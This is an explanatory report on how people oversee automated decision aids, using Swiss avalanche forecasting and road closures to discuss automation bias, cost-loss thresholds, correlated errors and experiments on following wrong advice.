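# How people oversee automated decision aids in dangerous and uncertain work

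## People, decision aids and the kinds of mistake

A decision aid is a rule, model or AI system that gives an estimate or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Avalanche forecasters, doctors, judges and the staff who screen reports of child abuse use decision aids. The overseer is the person who can accept, change or reject the aid's output, and an override is a final decision that differs from the aid's recommendation.

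Overseers can rely on an aid too much or too little. In many of these jobs, such as avalanche forecasting, they seldom find out whether a decision was right, so they have little evidence for judging how far to trust the aid or themselves.

### A forecaster's afternoon

The forecasters on duty at the WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research SLF in Davos meet at three on winter afternoons to agree on a forecast of the next day's avalanche danger in the Swiss Alps. Each forecaster brings a proposal, and a computer model supplies one more. The public forecast goes out at five.

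The proposals do not always match. In an interview with Hartl (2025) in *World of Science*, the forecaster and researcher Frank Techel discussed a day when one person proposes 3+, the other 4-, and the model gives 3+. The discussion then starts from the median, 3+, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why. The forecasters can also leave the model out if they are fairly sure it is wrong.

A one-step gap is ordinary. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, report that two forecasters are within one step of each other 95% of the time. In winter 2023/24, the model's output was within one step of the published forecast in 88% of cases. But the step from 3+ to 4- also changes the danger level from 3 to 4, and the public sees that whole number first.

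### The danger scale

The European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), an association of national and regional forecasting bodies, introduced the five-level scale in winter 1993/94. EAWS (2025) defines avalanche danger as the potential for avalanches to damage something of value. The danger level depends on how stable the snowpack is, how common the unstable spots are, and how large the avalanches could be. Forecasters assess these factors and read the level from a shared lookup table, which EAWS designed to minimize personal judgment.

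The frequencies and shares of deaths below are Swiss figures, from SLF's *Avalanche Bulletin Interpretation Guide* (2025).

| Danger level | What to expect | How often SLF forecasts it | Share of avalanche deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | People trigger avalanches only in isolated cases, mostly on extremely steep slopes | About 20% of the season | About 5% |
| 2, moderate | People can trigger avalanches, particularly on very steep slopes | About 50% | About 30% |
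| 3, considerable | People can easily trigger avalanches on steep slopes; some release on their own | About 30% | About 50% |
| 4, high | Avalanches, often very large, are likely to release on their own | A few days each winter | About 10% |
| 5, very high | Many very large avalanches, some reaching roads and villages | Very rarely | About 1% |

The steps between avalanche danger levels are uneven. Level 3 is probably about twice as dangerous as level 2, according to EAWS's *Avalanche danger scale*. Fewer people die at level 4 than at level 3, partly because level 4 is rare and partly because most people stay off the slopes when it occurs.

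From level 2 upwards, SLF divides each level for dry-snow avalanches into three sub-levels: minus for the bottom of the range, equals for the middle and plus for the top. Forecasters had used sub-levels internally since 2017 and began publishing them in December 2022. Heggli (2022) explained that skiers had been asking for more precision for years and that level 3 in particular covered a very broad range of conditions.

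A danger level describes a region. It cannot tell a skier whether one particular slope will hold.

### What the forecaster knows, and who acts on it

Swiss avalanche forecasters receive daily reports from about 80 observers and members of local avalanche commissions, along with snow and weather measurements from 142 automatic stations in the Alps. A physical simulation called SNOWPACK calculates the layers in the snow at each station. The danger-level model used in the afternoon discussion is a machine-learning model that uses the output of this simulation. SLF researchers trained it on past weather, simulated snow layers and danger levels that people had checked. It gives a probability for each of levels 1 to 4, but not for level 5.

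The model's inputs also don't include avalanches that have already come down. A forecaster who hears at noon that large slabs are releasing can use the news at once, while the model's output is still based on weather and simulated snow.

Nobody can look up the correct danger level the next day. An avalanche proves that the snow was unstable at one spot, but a slope with no reported avalanche proves much less, because it may have slid unseen in a storm or held only because nobody skied it. The level also expresses likelihood, so a forecast of level 4 can be good even if the day is quiet. SLF reviews its forecasts, partly by asking observers in the field to rate the danger themselves, but those ratings are judgments too. Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* that when a model and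 a forecaster disagree, it often stays unclear which of them was wrong.

Such feedback has two defects. It is mixed, because the same way of deciding sometimes looks right and sometimes looks wrong. It is also one-sided, because it arrives after only one of the possible decisions. For example, an official who closes a road never learns whether an avalanche would have hit a car on it.

Such officials are among the main users of the forecast. SLF writes it for communal avalanche services, road authorities, cableway operators, police, rescuers, mountain guides, villagers and skiers. Depending on who they are, they may close a road, blast a slope, evacuate a building or pick a gentler tour. SLF gives them recommendations rather than rules and expects them to assess local conditions themselves. A road official therefore uses the forecast much as the forecaster used the model, as one estimate to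 weigh against other evidence.

### Three ways to divide the work

An aid can advise the overseer before they form a view. This is quick, but the advice can anchor their judgement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high score for the risk of reoffending and then focuses more on evidence that fits it.

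Alternatively, the person judges first and then sees the aid. SLF worked this way when it introduced the danger-level model in winter 2021/22. According to PreventionWeb, a news site on disaster risk, three forecasters each made an assessment alone and merged the results at the three o'clock briefing. They consulted the model only after that. If it differed, they reviewed their assessment and sometimes revised it, as Techel told Ottmer (2022). The order is less strict now. Forecasters make their own proposals, but they can see model output while they work, and it probably influences them.

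In the remaining arrangement, the aid acts unless someone stops it. Above some exposed Alpine roads, sensors detect an avalanche as it releases and the system closes the road automatically, because a person could not react in time. The overseer accepts the aid's decision by doing nothing and must act deliberately to override it.

### Four outcomes

Whatever the arrangement, the aid is right or wrong, and the overseer follows it or does not.

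| | Overseer follows the aid | Overseer overrides the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Good advice used. Shading on a digital map shows that a familiar ski tour passes under avalanche paths, and the group changes its route. | Good advice rejected. The model's output drops to level 2 and the forecasters stay at 3, although the weak layer in the snow has in fact strengthened. |
| Aid is wrong | Bad advice followed. Map shading shows a descent of less than 30 degrees. The group skis it, and the slope is really 32 to 34 degrees. | Bad advice rejected. The model's output is too low because it lacks the news of large avalanches that day, and the forecasters set a higher level. |

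The map examples build on cases collected in Hartmann and Smith's *From Human Factors to Human-Technology Factors* (2026). The bad descent comes from a real accident in 2019. Skiers commonly treat 30 degrees as the slope angle above which slab avalanches become a serious possibility, so an error of a few degrees can matter a lot.

Automation bias belongs in the lower left cell. It means giving an aid's output more weight than it deserves against other evidence, and it produces two sorts of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka describes a commission error as following an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A road crew that ignores a loaded slope because the alarm is silent makes an omission error.

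Algorithm aversion, which belongs in the upper right cell, means giving an aid less weight than its record deserves, typically after seeing it err. It depends on people's confidence in their own judgment and their trust in the aid, which can change independently. A forecaster who has just had a bad week may lose self-confidence but trust the aid as much as before.

One case in either cell does not prove a bias. Suppose an aid is right 19 times in 20 and the overseer has no other evidence. Following the aid is sensible, even though it will lead to a mistake one time in 20. To show bias, a researcher has to know how much weight the aid deserved. Skitka established this in the laboratory by telling participants that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges was making an error.

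Forecasters have no such gauge. In Techel's example of the weak layer, the model's output often falls a little sooner than the forecasters' rating when danger from old snow is easing from level 3 to level 2. Either the forecasters are too cautious or the model fails to detect the weak layer, and SLF has not worked out which. The same override therefore belongs in the upper right or lower right cell, depending on the state of the buried snow, which nobody has observed.

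### Why over-caution is a separate matter

Over-caution means taking protective action when the probability of harm is below the action threshold, the probability above which acting leads to smaller losses, on average, than doing nothing. An official can be over-cautious by following an aid that overstates the danger or by overriding one that rightly advises against acting. Over-caution therefore has no cell of its own in the table, which compares the overseer's decision with the aid's advice rather than with the probability of harm.

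The outcome of a decision doesn't show whether it was right. A miss is a failure to act on a danger, and a false alarm is protective action when no danger followed. If an official closes a road and the slope holds, the closure is a false alarm, but it may still have been the right decision, given the harm a landslide could have done to a bus full of passengers.

Techel's phrase "too cautious" is less precise than this, because a danger level is an estimate, not an action. SLF deliberately separates the two. Its *Danger levels* explains that forecasters rate the danger regardless of how many people are out, so a sunny Saturday and a stormy Tuesday can have the same level but very different risks. A forecaster who raises the level a step "to be safe" is mixing a decision into the estimate, and the road official may then add their own safety margin.

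### Where these ideas came from

The worry about human overseers is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set that includes taking over when something goes wrong.

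An operator who rarely has to step in is out of practice when an emergency comes. Manual skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing the results. Operators also need a current picture of the process. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an emergency doesn't have that time, yet needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

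Bainbridge thought monitoring was no easier. When almost nothing happens on a screen, people cannot watch it for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping. Also, if a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this an "impossible task".

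Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and some anecdotes, including one about a plant where managers had to stay overnight or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her argument applies only partly to Swiss avalanche forecasting, because the forecasters still produce a full assessment every day, which keeps them in practice, and they have hours rather than seconds to decide. It would apply more strongly if SLF let the model write the routine forecasts and called on people only in unusual winters. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Today's senior forecasters also learned the job before the models arrived.

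The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) were already using it in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA paper on cockpit aids. They later tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and, in *Automation bias*, defined the term as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Some recent writers use it more broadly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use it to mean any tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

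### What effective oversight would require

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, asked what it would take for oversight to work, at a time when the European Union was about to require it for high-risk AI. They start from the view that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and propose that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

To be effective, an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not allow. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Having fitting intentions means wanting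 to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The paper defines moral responsibility as the first three together. An organisation therefore cannot make someone a responsible overseer just by appointing them. A person who has no power to intervene, or no way of knowing when to, is neither effective nor responsible for the result.

Accountability can improve or weaken oversight. Overseers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report for every override, they may let a doubtful output stand. The effect could depend largely on whether they answer for how things turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached the decision (process accountability).

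Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from conceptual analysis and do not test whether overseers who meet them catch more errors. They also do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, arguing that this varies with the job. The Swiss forecasters clearly have causal power, since they can exclude the model or argue for a higher or lower level. Their epistemic access is harder to establish. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, but a forecaster who never learns whether the weak layer was still there can hardly tell whether they knew enough.

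## What decision theory predicts

Decision theory gives overseers a way to judge whether a decision was sound given what they knew, even if they never learn how it turned out. The sound choice is the action with the lowest average loss, calculated from the probability of harm and how bad each mistake would be. This standard can be uncomfortable to apply, because a sound precaution against a rare danger usually looks unnecessary afterwards.

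### The action threshold

Suppose that closing a mountain road for a day costs C, counting lost business, missed appointments and long detours. Leaving the road open costs nothing if no avalanche hits anyone, and L if one does. If the probability of harm is p, leaving the road open costs p × L on average. Closing is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than the ratio C/L, called the action threshold.

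With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2%. An official who closes the road when the probability is just above 2% decides correctly, but in about 98 of 100 such closures nothing would have happened.

Meteorologists have long used this rule to work out what a forecast is worth. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run up the hill, and a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is $60 to $600, so the boy should raise the alarm once the probability of a wolf reaches 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, even if his probabilities were perfectly reliable.

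These high false-alarm rates apply only when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Many closures happen at higher probabilities, where false alarms are less common. Roulston and Smith show that if every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, 49% of alarms would be false with a 2% threshold. On most roads, high probabilities are rare, so the real share should be between 49% and 98%.

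The road through Little Cottonwood Canyon in Utah is the only link between Salt Lake City and two ski resorts, and 57% of it lies in known avalanche paths. Blattenberger and Fowles (2014), in *Avalanche Forecasting*, analysed 2,822 observations from 1995 to 2008, most of them single days. The road was closed in 12.5% of them, and an avalanche crossed it in 3.6%. Even if every avalanche came down during a closure, 71% of the closures had none. Some closures were for control work with artillery, so they were not all false alarms. The cost-loss rule predicts a share of roughly this size, so a share that large is not evidence of over-caution.

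### Skill and willingness to act

An official who closes the road too often might be poor at recognising danger, or might recognise it well but be very unwilling to risk leaving the road open. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, separates these two explanations.

The theory treats everything the official knows on a given morning as a single score for how dangerous things look. Scores are higher on average on dangerous days than on safe ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread within each group, and it reflects how well the official can tell danger from safety. The criterion is the score above which the official closes the road, so a lower criterion means a greater willingness to raise an alarm.

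The table shows three imaginary officials over 10,000 winter days. On 400 of those days, an avalanche would hurt someone if the road stayed open. The losses are again 1 for a closure and 50 for a miss, and the scores follow normal distributions.

| Official | Dangerous days with road closed | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2, criterion halfway between the two averages | 337 | 63 | 1,523 | About 5,000 |
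| d′ of 2, criterion at the 2% threshold | 365 | 35 | 2,497 | About 4,600 |
| d′ of 3, criterion at the 2% threshold | 384 | 16 | 993 | About 2,200 |

The two officials with a d′ of 2 are equally skilled. The one who closes at 2% has almost 1,000 more false alarms and is right on only 75% of days, compared with 84% for the other. That official still does better, because having 28 fewer misses outweighs the extra closures. Greater skill, shown in the bottom row, reduces both kinds of error.

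A researcher therefore can't tell from false alarms alone whether an official lacks skill or is unusually cautious. The researcher also needs the number of misses, and a well-run road may have too few for that number to be useful.

### How blame moves the threshold

The calculation so far uses the costs to everyone, but the official who decides may feel them differently. After a fatal avalanche, the official may face an inquiry, while most of the cost of a needless closure falls on hotels and commuters. If the official feels all of L but only a tenth of C, the threshold drops from 1/50 (2%) to 0.1/50 (0.2%).

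When the probability is between 0.2% and 2%, this official closes a road that should stay open. At 0.5%, for example, each closure costs the valley 1 and prevents an average loss of 0.25. The official may be judging the snow well, so a better forecast would not correct the over-caution. Blame can also make an official too reluctant to close the road. If hoteliers complain about every closure and a higher authority would answer for an accident, the official might feel all of C but only a fifth of L, and wait until the probability reaches 10% before closing.

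A decision aid complicates this, because people may blame an official more for a mistake made against its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their examples are a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail, and a doctor who skips a test the algorithm advised.

In their notation, the threshold is the loss from a needless precaution divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from a miss. In the road example, the extra loss from a miss is 49, because a closure would have meant a loss of 1 anyway, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 49), the same 2% as before. A personal penalty of 50 for keeping the road open against the aid's advice, if someone is then hurt, lowers the threshold to 1/100, or 1%, when the aid recommends closing. A penalty of 1 for a needless closure against the aid's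 advice raises the threshold to 2/51, or about 4%, when the aid recommends staying open.

So the same official becomes more cautious after one recommendation and less cautious after the other. In both cases they follow the aid more than they should and make too little use of what they know about the road. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make decisions worse than having no aid. They suggest that designers issue the feared recommendation less often, or have the aid give none in borderline cases, so that people fall back on their own knowledge. The model assumes the penalties rather than measuring them, so evidence of their real size has to come from the experiments on accountability.

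There is also an argument for deliberately raising fewer alarms, because the public may stop heeding them if too many are false. In a version of Roulston and Smith's model where people heed warnings less as false alarms increase, the best warning threshold for a cheap precaution can be as high as 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The benefit of a higher threshold shrinks to less than 5% of the expected cost when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. The argument is also weaker for a road than for a public warning, because a locked barrier stops drivers whether or not they trust it.

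### Unknown costs and probabilities

The cost-loss rule assumes that the official knows C, L and p. In practice all three are uncertain.

If L could be anything from 20 to 100, the threshold could be anything from 5% down to 1%, so nobody can say that a closure at 3% was over-cautious. Anywhere in that range, an official should still close the road at 10% and keep it open at 0.5%. The rule also assumes that closing the road prevents the whole loss. If half the drivers would take another road that is just as exposed, closing prevents only half the loss and the threshold doubles to 4%.

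Errors in the probability can be larger and harder to notice. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Avalanche Decision-Making and the Relevance of Stability Tests*, Ebert gives an example based on stability tests, which skiers use to check a slope before crossing it. Suppose a test flags 80% of unsafe slopes and 10% of safe ones. If 1 slope in 100 is unsafe, Ebert's rough figure for avalanche danger level 3, then a flagged slope has about a 1 in 13 chance of being unsafe. At level 2, with 1 unsafe slope in 400, the chance is about 1 in 50.

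The test result is the same on both days, but the probability of danger differs by a factor of four. A person who ignores how common the danger was beforehand will act at the wrong point, even with an accurate test and a clear idea of the consequences. Ebert describes the inputs as ballpark figures, and the real starting rates may be much lower.

### Hazard and risk on Swiss roads

Stoffel and Schweizer (2008) advise local avalanche services in Switzerland to evaluate the weather and snow, then assess the hazard for each avalanche path, and then decide on measures such as road closures and evacuations. The cost-loss rule applies to the last step.

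*Risk-oriented vs hazard-oriented decision-making for opening and closing of traffic routes* (Bründl, Stoffel and Steinkogler, 2018) reports that Swiss services in practice decide by hazard, closing a road when they consider an avalanche too likely to reach it. A risk-based decision would also take into account who is on the road and what would happen to them. Many Alpine countries already use risk and cost to decide on permanent defences such as snow barriers, so Bründl and colleagues ask why closures should be different.

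The difference between the probability of an avalanche and the probability of harm matters less when the cost of closing the road also depends on traffic. Suppose an avalanche has a 20% chance of reaching the road. In afternoon traffic, a vehicle would be in its path one time in four, so the probability of harm is 5%. At three in the morning, a vehicle might be there one time in 200, which lowers the probability of harm to 0.1%. With a fixed threshold of 2%, the official should close the road in the afternoon and leave it open at night. But if the cost of closing the road falls in proportion to traffic, the threshold at night drops to 0.04%, and the official should close the road then too.

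For a single road, a rule based on hazard alone can come close to the best decision. It works less well across different roads, because a hazard that justifies closing a road with a safe alternative ten minutes away may not justify closing a village's only route to a hospital.

Bründl and colleagues instead propose estimating the risk to an individual road user and comparing it with a level that society accepts. This protects each driver equally but leaves out the cost of closing the road. *Dealing with the White Death*, an article on avalanche protection for traffic routes that includes a Swiss case study, weighs the reduction in risk against the net benefit to society.

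Bründl and colleagues conclude that risk-based decisions run into difficulty when the legal system is not based on risk. An official who expects a court to consider only the hazard has little reason to consider traffic, which again raises the problem of blame.

In December 2025, the Swiss research magazine Horizons described closing a road as ultimately a gut decision. It also reported on a simulation by Julia Glaus of SLF that shows, almost in real time, which stretches of road an avalanche could bury. Glaus tested it during avalanche blasting near Davos. The system needs instruments in the valley and on the mountain, which limits where services can use it. It could improve the estimate of p, but the official would still have to judge C and L.

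### When an override helps

The same reasoning applies to a person who oversees an aid. Suppose an aid answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The overseer corrects 40 of its 100 errors but also overturns 45 of its right answers. The final decisions are right in 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 cases, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

The overseer in this example caught 40% of the aid's errors and spoiled only 5% of its right answers. But the aid gave nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the overseer spoiled slightly more answers than they fixed. As an aid becomes more accurate, its overseer has to be more selective about overriding it to avoid making the results worse.

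Accuracy treats all errors as equal, however. In forecast verification, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, works out the total expense by charging C for each hit or false alarm and L for each miss. The same 85 overrides can look very different on this basis:

| What the overrides did | Effect on accuracy | Effect on cost (C = 1, L = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the road in 40 cases where the aid had missed a danger, and needlessly in 45 others | Falls to 89.5% | Saves 1,915 |
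| Reopened the road in 40 cases where the aid had raised a false alarm, and wrongly in 45 others | Falls to 89.5% | Adds 2,165 |

Real overrides would prevent some misses and cause others. Given how the errors are weighted here, the overseer does more good than harm if they prevent even one more miss than they cause.

The overseer therefore needs different standards for different overrides. Closing the road against the aid's advice is worthwhile if it prevents harm more than 1 time in 50, while opening it against the aid's advice is worthwhile only if harm follows less than 1 time in 50. Overriding whenever one is more likely right than wrong, which is sensible when both mistakes are equally bad, would stop many useful closures on this road and permit some very dangerous openings.

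For the same reason, a study that reports only whether people improved an aid's accuracy may lead to the wrong conclusion about their supervision. It needs to report which errors they removed and which they added.

### Why independence matters

An overseer's ability to choose the right cases to override depends on what they know that the aid does not. A simple vote illustrates the value of independent knowledge.

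Three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 42% of cases and exactly two are right in another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If two of the judges copy the third, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single judge. This is also true if only one judge copies another, because those two always outvote the third.

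The Swiss practice of starting from the median of several proposals can similarly benefit when the proposals are independent. It loses some of that benefit if forecasters look at the model's output before making their own proposals.

Independence is hard to judge from the outside. Blattenberger and Fowles retell a story about four avalanche forecasters at Red Mountain Pass in Colorado whose forecasts were about equally accurate. Between them, the forecasters said they looked at 31 variables, but each used fewer than ten and only one was common to all four. Because avalanche variables overlap heavily, these different lists may contain much the same information, and the forecasters may have had less to teach each other than the lists suggest.

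An aid's output can also depend on its user's own judgment. The model that Blattenberger and Fowles built for the Utah road uses the forecasters' own hazard rating as an input, along with the number of artillery shots they fired. A forecaster who treated its output as a second opinion would partly be counting their own opinion twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this kind of double counting can be. In its medical example, 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor has seen, the second flag adds no information, and a doctor who treats the flags as independent would put the probability at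 83.1% when it is still 6.5%.

The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect. It can make an overseer's estimates less accurate than they would be without the aid, even when the aid contains new information. Suppose an overseer estimates the danger by averaging ten equally good clues, and an aid averages five clues, four of which the overseer already has. Used properly, the one new clue would reduce the overseer's average squared error by about 9%. If the overseer instead treats the aid as a separate source and weights it by its accuracy, the four shared clues count twice and the error is about 2% higher than it would be without the aid.

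Amin and colleagues predict that the best arrangement depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, even people who double count the shared information benefit from an aid. With moderate overlap, a weak aid makes their decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. With high overlap, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The model assumes that people know how accurate each source is and misjudge only the overlap, but real overseers may misjudge both.

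### How much a person can add to a model

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining a person's and an aid's judgments on yes-or-no questions is safe in general. Such rules include averaging their two probabilities and trusting whichever is more confident. Even if both parties are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, any fixed rule that doesn't always defer to the same party will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two.

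Calibration describes all of a person's forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability of an avalanche on 100 days, and avalanches occur on 90 of them. The forecaster is well calibrated, but the model may have disagreed only on the ten days without an avalanche. The forecaster's 90% would then be no guide to how likely an avalanche is on days when the two disagree.

The theorem allows one exception. It is safe to let one party decide and the other step in only when completely certain, but being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee. The exception supports using an overseer to catch obvious errors, such as a model that rates a slope stable while avalanches are coming down it.

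The result applies to the worst case and counts all errors equally. An organisation can still learn whether the person or the aid tends to be right when they disagree, if it records what the person thought, what the aid recommended and what happened. One-sided feedback makes that record difficult to build.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who does not know how good the aid is. If the person knew exactly how the aid's output related to the truth, any new information in it would help. Without that knowledge, whether the aid is guaranteed to help depends on how its errors relate to the person's. If its output is related to the truth to at least some minimum degree, and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's, cautious use of the aid is certain to help.

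If the errors do go together, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their errors and the aid's, δ is the smallest covariance between the aid's output and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. With δ = 0.5 and n = 20%, γ must stay below 0.1. For a worse forecaster, with n = 60%, the limit rises to 0.3. So when errors overlap, people with weak judgment can rely on the aid most safely. Byun and Wilder regard this as a step towards automation.

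Researchers compared the errors of people and large language models on forecasting and social science questions and found them positively correlated. Asking the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Those tasks are very different from snow science, and a model that runs on weather data may fail in different ways from one trained on human writing.

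*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a limit on error correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better partner. The exact limit is hard to rely on because the paper describes it inconsistently. In the simplified formula, the limit rises with accuracy, to 0.8 for partners who are each right 80% of the time, but the paper also says that nearly perfect partners need a correlation close to zero.

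*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making (2025)* measures how much useful information one party has that the other's decisions do not reflect. In its tests, models with more of this information improved people's decisions more. An organisation choosing an aid should therefore consider what it would add to its staff's knowledge, as well as how accurate it is alone. The same reasoning applies when Swiss forecasters override the danger-level model. An override based on reports of fresh avalanches, which the model lacks, is better justified than one based on the simulated snow layers it already uses.

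### Why sound caution looks wrong

Suppose an official closes a road 20 times each winter, each time when the probability of harm is 2%, which is the right threshold for the costs used above. In about two winters out of three, none of the closures will prevent any harm.

Even a long record may not settle whether the official is too cautious. If the true probability that someone would have been hurt was 2% each time, there is a 13% chance that 100 closures in a row were all unnecessary. If it was only 0.2%, the chance is 82%. A run of 100 unnecessary closures is some evidence of over-caution, but it takes five winters to collect and could easily occur even if the official's decisions were sound. The calculation also assumes that the official learns each time whether someone would have been hurt, which is usually impossible to tell once the road is closed.

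A bolder colleague who keeps the road open at a 2% risk has equally quiet winters. The colleague sees traffic pass safely and has good reason to feel confident, while the careful official sees an empty road, a slope that held and angry drivers. Both have the same evidence about the snow, but it seems to confirm the bold decision and contradict the careful one. The careful official may therefore lose self-confidence or stop trusting the aid that recommended closing the road.

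Ebert describes a skier, Christelle, who on days with moderate avalanche danger stays off every slope that fails a stability test, then watches less careful skiers cross those slopes unharmed. On Ebert's figures, about 49 in 50 such crossings should be safe. She may conclude that the test is useless and ignore it on a day with high danger, when a failed test means a one-in-four chance of triggering an avalanche.

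The test is still useful. By the same figures, a slope that passes it on a moderate day has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being unsafe. Choosing that slope over the other cuts Christelle's risk by a factor of about 35. She cannot see this, because both slopes will almost certainly hold.

In other jobs, one-sided feedback may push people towards more caution. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble, but can learn that a released defendant committed a crime. The judge therefore sees only mistaken releases, and a judge who learns only from visible mistakes will detain more people over time. When a road is closed, by contrast, everybody can see if the slope held. The direction of the effect depends on what people can observe after acting, and experiments on feedback can test how strongly they respond.

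### When to trust intuition

If records are poor, an overseer may have to rely on a feeling that the aid is wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when to trust such feelings. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and other experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

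"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" treats skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds an expert of patterns learned earlier, even if the expert can't say what it was. For this to work, the environment must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough chances to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers have no comparable advantage, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information.

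People can learn from imperfect cues. Poker involves luck, but good players learn to recognise favourable bets because they play many hands and see the results. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of typhoid often came true. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected the patients because he did not wash his hands.

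Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. It often comes from how well the evidence fits together, and evidence from a single source fits together very well. An overseer who double counts an aid's advice will therefore tend to be more wrong and also feel more certain.

Even skilled people make inconsistent judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time. An overseer who overrides an aid on some days and accepts it on others, given the same evidence, adds this kind of inconsistency.

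Kahneman and Klein also found that expertise is usually patchy. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. An avalanche forecaster may have good intuition about how wind builds up snow on a slope, which observers can often check the same day, but has had very little chance to learn what level 5 conditions look like. A road official may know exactly where avalanches tend to stop but have no reliable sense of the difference between a 2% and a 0.2% chance that one will hit a car.

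## Experiments on following wrong advice

Decision theory sets out when an overseer should override an aid, but not how people behave when the aid is wrong. To study this behavior, researchers usually plant errors in an aid's output and see who notices. The researchers know the right answer, which avalanche forecasters never do, but they give participants far more wrong advice than most real aids would.

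### The flight simulator

In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simple flight simulator to compare the errors of people who had a computer aid with those of people who had only their instruments (*Does automation bias decision-making?*). A report to NASA by Skitka, which gives the same sample size and error rates, describes the task in detail.

The 80 participants, all students, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid gave correct instructions for 88, wrong instructions for six and no alert for six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

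Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without an aid. Commission errors were more frequent, with students following 65% of the aid's wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on their screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

The students believed that the aid made some mistakes, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it took over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A follow-up experiment tested whether accountability would change this.

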